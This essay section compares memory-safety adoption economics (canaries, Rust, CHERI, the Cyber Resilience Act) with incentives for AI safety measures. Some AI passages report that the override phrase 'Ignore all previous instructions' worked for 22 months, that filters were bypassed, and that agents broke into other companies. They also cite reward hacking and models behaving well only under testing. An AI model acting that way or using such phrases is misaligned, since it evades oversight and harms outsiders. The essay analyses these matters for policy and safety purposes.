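Someone choosing between two routers can compare their prices and speeds but not whether they use stack canaries. Watson, Baldwin and colleagues made a general argument about this problem in *It is time to standardize principles and practices for software memory safety*, published in the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* in February 2025. The article had 21 authors from universities and companies including Google, Microsoft and Arm.

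They focus mainly on "strong" memory safety, which reliably prevents whole classes of memory corruption. Two ways to get it are writing programs in a language such as Rust and running them on CHERI, a processor design that stores bounds with every pointer. They class canaries, address randomization, control-flow integrity and memory tagging as weaker, because attackers can guess a secret or bypass the check.

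The argument starts with buyers, who can't recognise strong memory safety or be confident that a vendor has delivered it, so they don't ask for it. A vendor that provides it anyway has to take engineers away from features that customers do ask for. A vendor that keeps its present methods can truthfully say they are normal for the industry. It saves money now, and if attackers later exploit a bug, most of the damage is spread across customers and the public, and the vendor is rarely liable. Each vendor can therefore make a reasonable business decision that leaves society worse off, which economists call a market failure.

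In a longer version of the article, Watson and colleagues compare the software industry with car making before safety regulation, when owners bought kits to correct dangerous designs. Companies now buy security products to protect software that its makers could have built more safely. People will evidently pay for security, but much of the money goes to dealing with the results of bad software.

The magazine's version of *It Is Time to Standardize Principles and Practices for Software Memory Safety* states that the problem reflects a market failure. In their own copy, the authors say only that slow adoption "may reflect a potential market failure". The cautious wording is better supported, because the authors leave detailed economic analysis to others and some companies have paid for memory safety without pressure from buyers. Over about six years, Android's developers moved most new code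 to memory-safe languages, and the share of Android's reported vulnerabilities that involved memory safety fell from 76% to 24%. Cloudflare, which carries web traffic for other companies, rewrote an important program in Rust and found the new version more efficient as well as safer.

Google and Cloudflare have to maintain this software themselves for years, whereas a router maker can largely ignore its product after selling it. The market-failure argument therefore fits routers much better.

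### The proposed standards

Watson and colleagues want standards that let a buyer ask for a level of memory safety without naming a product. A government could require "strong memory safety", and suppliers could offer either a system written in Rust or C code on CHERI hardware. The standards would define several levels of assurance and give separate guidance for new systems and old code. Mitigations such as canaries would be an early step, and stricter requirements would follow.

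One of their examples is a rule requiring strong memory safety in every wireless access point shipped after 2034. In their timeline, nearly all new security-critical systems reach that level by 2037, and most other new systems reach it between 2038 and 2047.

They also warn that if a government mandated a technology before it was ready and the attempt failed, companies might turn against memory safety in general. Waiting is also risky, because a company can always hope that next year's research will make the work cheaper.

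AI makes this hope more reasonable. By the longer article's figures, rewriting a billion lines of code would cost about $1 trillion, or $1,000 a line. Alex Rebert, a Google engineer who co-wrote the article, suggested in a talk that AI translation might bring widespread memory safety forward from about 2060 to 2035, though both dates had question marks beside them (Rebert (2026), in *Memory Safety at Scale*). The alternatives still need a lot of processing power and memory. Rebert's slides quote estimates that Fil-C, which makes existing C programs memory-safe, needs up to four times as many processor cycles and three to six times as much memory. A company that believes the 2035 date may decide to do nothing until then.

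### Have rules changed adoption?

Some government buyers have a way to request protections as basic as canaries or address randomization, though according to the longer article no such way is widely adopted. Common Criteria's *PP OS 4.3*, a set of requirements for certifying operating systems, has entries for both. DISA's *General Purpose Operating System Security Requirements Guide* (2025), written for the US Defense Department, gives non-executable memory and address randomization as examples of suitable protection. But the main operating systems had both by 2007, so their makers were already doing what the 2025 guide describes. The guide also doesn't help someone buying a home router.

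Advice to the wider industry has been voluntary, so a vendor whose customers don't care about memory safety can ignore it. *Product Security Bad Practices* (2025), from the FBI and the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, asked companies that supply critical infrastructure to publish a plan by the end of 2025 for removing memory corruption from their most important code, but it is explicitly non-binding. In June 2025, CISA's *New Guidance Released Reducing Memory Related Vulnerabilities* (2025) again only encouraged organisations to support memory-safe languages.

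The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) is a binding law on products with digital elements, including routers and cameras. It requires makers to limit the impact of incidents with "appropriate exploitation mitigation mechanisms and techniques", as reproduced in Danish Standards' *Essential Cybersecurity Requirements and Definitions* (2025). The law applies from 11 December 2027, according to the encyclopedia entry *Cyber Resilience Act*, so nobody can yet measure its effect. That effect will depend largely on what regulators accept as "appropriate".

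Rules can change what people do, though people may follow them without understanding them. In *From Paranoia to Compliance*, Busch, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2025) read 316 questions about securing computers posted between 2017 and 2023 on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer websites. Most of the people asking either feared an attack or were trying to comply with a rule. One wanted a script to check a container (a packaged program) to avoid having to prove every point of a security standard by hand. Busch and colleagues found that some administrators applied measures blindly and made mistakes as a result. People who post questions are probably more confused than average, so this is weak evidence of how common the problem is.

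The clearest effects in the eight cases came from organisations that could withhold something a company wanted. Phones began to run only position-independent programs, which helped change minds at Fedora. GrapheneOS won't support a phone without memory tagging, and Motorola agreed to its terms. The US government imposed export controls on Fable 5, and Anthropic had a stricter filter within weeks. These rules were also narrow enough that everyone could tell whether a company had complied.

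### Earlier lessons from security for AI

Others have looked to computer security for lessons about AI, though mostly about which defences work and less about who will pay for them. Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, draw six comparisons:

- A language model reads its developer's instructions and a user's text as one stream, so a user can slip in new instructions. Memory corruption similarly lets an attacker's data act as part of the program.
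- Finding a new way past a model's safety training takes much less effort than building a defence, as with undiscovered software flaws.
- Developers usually add safety training to a finished model, and security that engineers add late tends to leave gaps.
- Reward hacking resembles the way a network operator can attract other people's internet traffic by announcing false routes.
- A model may behave well only while someone is testing it. Some malicious programs already do this when they detect a test machine.
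- Where a failure would be catastrophic, developers need mathematical proof or something close to it.

They predict that attackers will keep succeeding until developers design safety in from the start, and that keeping control of advanced models will be hard. They report that for 22 months, people could get around a developer's instructions in OpenAI's leading models by typing "Ignore all previous instructions".

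Anthropic's filters are some evidence against the first prediction. They are added to a finished model, and they made attacks much harder without requiring a new kind of model, though Amazon's researchers still found a way past Fable's filters.

The history of mitigations also complicates the advice to design safety in. Companies adopted canaries and randomization because they could add them to existing code, even though, as Williams-King and colleagues rightly say, these measures never ended attacks on C programs. According to their paper, NASA spent about $30 million a year, or $75 per line, on a 400,000-line program to keep errors to 0.01 per thousand lines. That is about four errors in the whole program, compared with at least 6,000 in ordinary code of that length. Few companies would pay that much unless a failure could kill someone, so AI developers, too, will probably adopt add-on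 measures first.

*Security Mindset*, an essay by someone who has attacked and defended computer systems for a living since 2000, describes how incentives affect security. In the author's experience, how strongly an organisation's leaders supported security, including through pay, best predicted how many security flaws its software had. One employer threatened to dismiss anyone who marked a flaw as fixed without fixing it. But the essay also cites TJX, a retailer whose share price soon recovered after one of the largest data breaches in history. If share prices recover that quickly, leaders have little financial reason to prevent the next breach. This is one person's experience, though it agrees with the market-failure argument.

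In an unsigned Arbital comment replying to people who want AI researchers to think like security experts, the writer argues that the costs and benefits in AI are quite different. The writer says some safety proposals would fail simply because they make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run, and would work on those problems before worrying about subtler flaws. The history of bounds checking supports addressing cost first. Hardly anyone used SoftBound's proven but slow protection, while Google deployed weaker checks across nearly all of its services.

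### Where AI differs

An AI safety measure can take away part of what the customer is paying for, as Fable's filters do, whereas a stack canary doesn't change what a router does. Developers are less likely to adopt a measure that makes their product less useful, especially when a competitor's model will answer the questions theirs won't. The exception is safety training that also makes a model more useful, as InstructGPT's did.

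The worst harms from AI may fall on people who have no dealings with the developer, which also makes developers less likely to pay for safety. Even full legal liability wouldn't entirely correct this, because a developer can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a measure costs $1 billion a year and eliminates a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a disaster that would do $10 trillion of damage. The measure prevents an average of $10 billion of damage a year, ten times its cost. But it saves a developer worth $500 billion at most $0.5 billion a year on average, so a developer that considered only its finances would refuse to pay for it.

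Exploit mitigations spread after years of repeated attacks, and Linus Torvalds could ask whether anyone had seen a realistic attack before he accepted a slower kernel. The first clear evidence of an AI catastrophe might come too late for companies to learn from it, which makes them less likely to spend on safety beforehand. Near misses can provide some of that evidence earlier. OpenAI paused training after its agents broke into other companies, and developers will probably spend more on safety after incidents like that.

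AI also differs in that a safety measure may have to guard against the model itself. Computer security already deals with intelligent attackers, but the bugs they exploit don't actively help them. Arbital's *AI safety mindset* points out that an AI system may find clever ways to get what it is optimizing for, and that designers should try not to make it an adversary. A measure can also make a model look better behaved than it is, as Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning showed, so a developer may spend its money on the wrong measure.

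However, a model that misbehaves can also damage its developer's own systems and research, which gives the developer a selfish reason to monitor the agents it uses itself. Overall, developers are probably more likely to pay for monitoring inside the company and less likely to pay for measures whose success is hard to check.

Far fewer people also have to agree to a safety measure in AI. Thousands of developers would have to act before control-flow integrity became normal on Linux, but a handful of AI companies set the defaults for most users of the leading models, and each can change a filter for all its users at once. This makes adoption more likely, because one decision is enough and nobody has to recompile anything, but a company's bad decision also affects everyone who uses its models.

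Developers of models with downloadable weights can't make anyone run a filter, so they have little reason to pay for one. These models also make other companies less likely to pay for filters, since customers who dislike a filter can move to a model without one.

Costs also change much faster in AI than they did for exploit mitigations. Position-independent programs took more than a decade to become standard on Linux, while Cunningham and colleagues cut the computing needed for Anthropic's weapons filter by more than 90% in about a year. Fast progress makes developers more likely to pay for safeguards that need extra computing, because one that is too expensive now may be affordable by the next model. But the models change just as fast, so developers have to keep testing and retraining their safeguards. Fast progress also lets a competitor gain more in each month of waiting, which makes developers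 less likely to adopt safeguards that take time.

### Limits of the comparison

Eight cases are too few to tell five explanations apart. If each explanation is either true or false of a case, there are 32 possible combinations, and the table covers at most eight of them. Google's bounds checks nearly fit all five explanations: the overhead was low, Google could fix what broke, it both paid for the checks and benefited from them, it could afford the servers, and its programs crashed less. Any one of these might have been enough for Google to adopt the checks, or it might have needed them all.

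The rows aren't independent either. Google makes important decisions in four of them and Anthropic in three, so some of the apparent pattern may reflect the habits of two companies. Most of the evidence about AI comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which chose what to publish. If a company tried a safety measure and quietly dropped it, there may be no record of it.

Knowing the outcomes also makes it too easy to find reasons for them. If Google had turned on memory tagging for every Pixel, its control over the chip, the operating system and the price would have seemed like an obvious explanation. It didn't, so the slow processor cores seem like an obvious explanation instead.

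The overheads come from very different measurements. Researchers timed canaries on standard test programs, while Google averaged bounds checks over its whole fleet. The 24% for Anthropic's first filter is an estimate from *Constitutional Classifiers*, which applied a cost per token to a sample of real requests and assumed an efficient implementation. The figures of 0.30% for bounds checks and 1% for a filter therefore don't show that bounds checks cost a company less. But the drop from 24% to 1% is so large that differences in method probably don't explain most of it.

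The Cyber Resilience Act allows a better test, because researchers can make predictions before the outcome is known. If router makers leave out canaries because buyers can't see them, enforcing the Act should increase their use from December 2027, mostly among companies that sell in Europe. If old build tools are the main reason, canaries should spread only as companies replace those tools, wherever they sell. Researchers could check by repeating Yu and colleagues' count on newly downloaded firmware.
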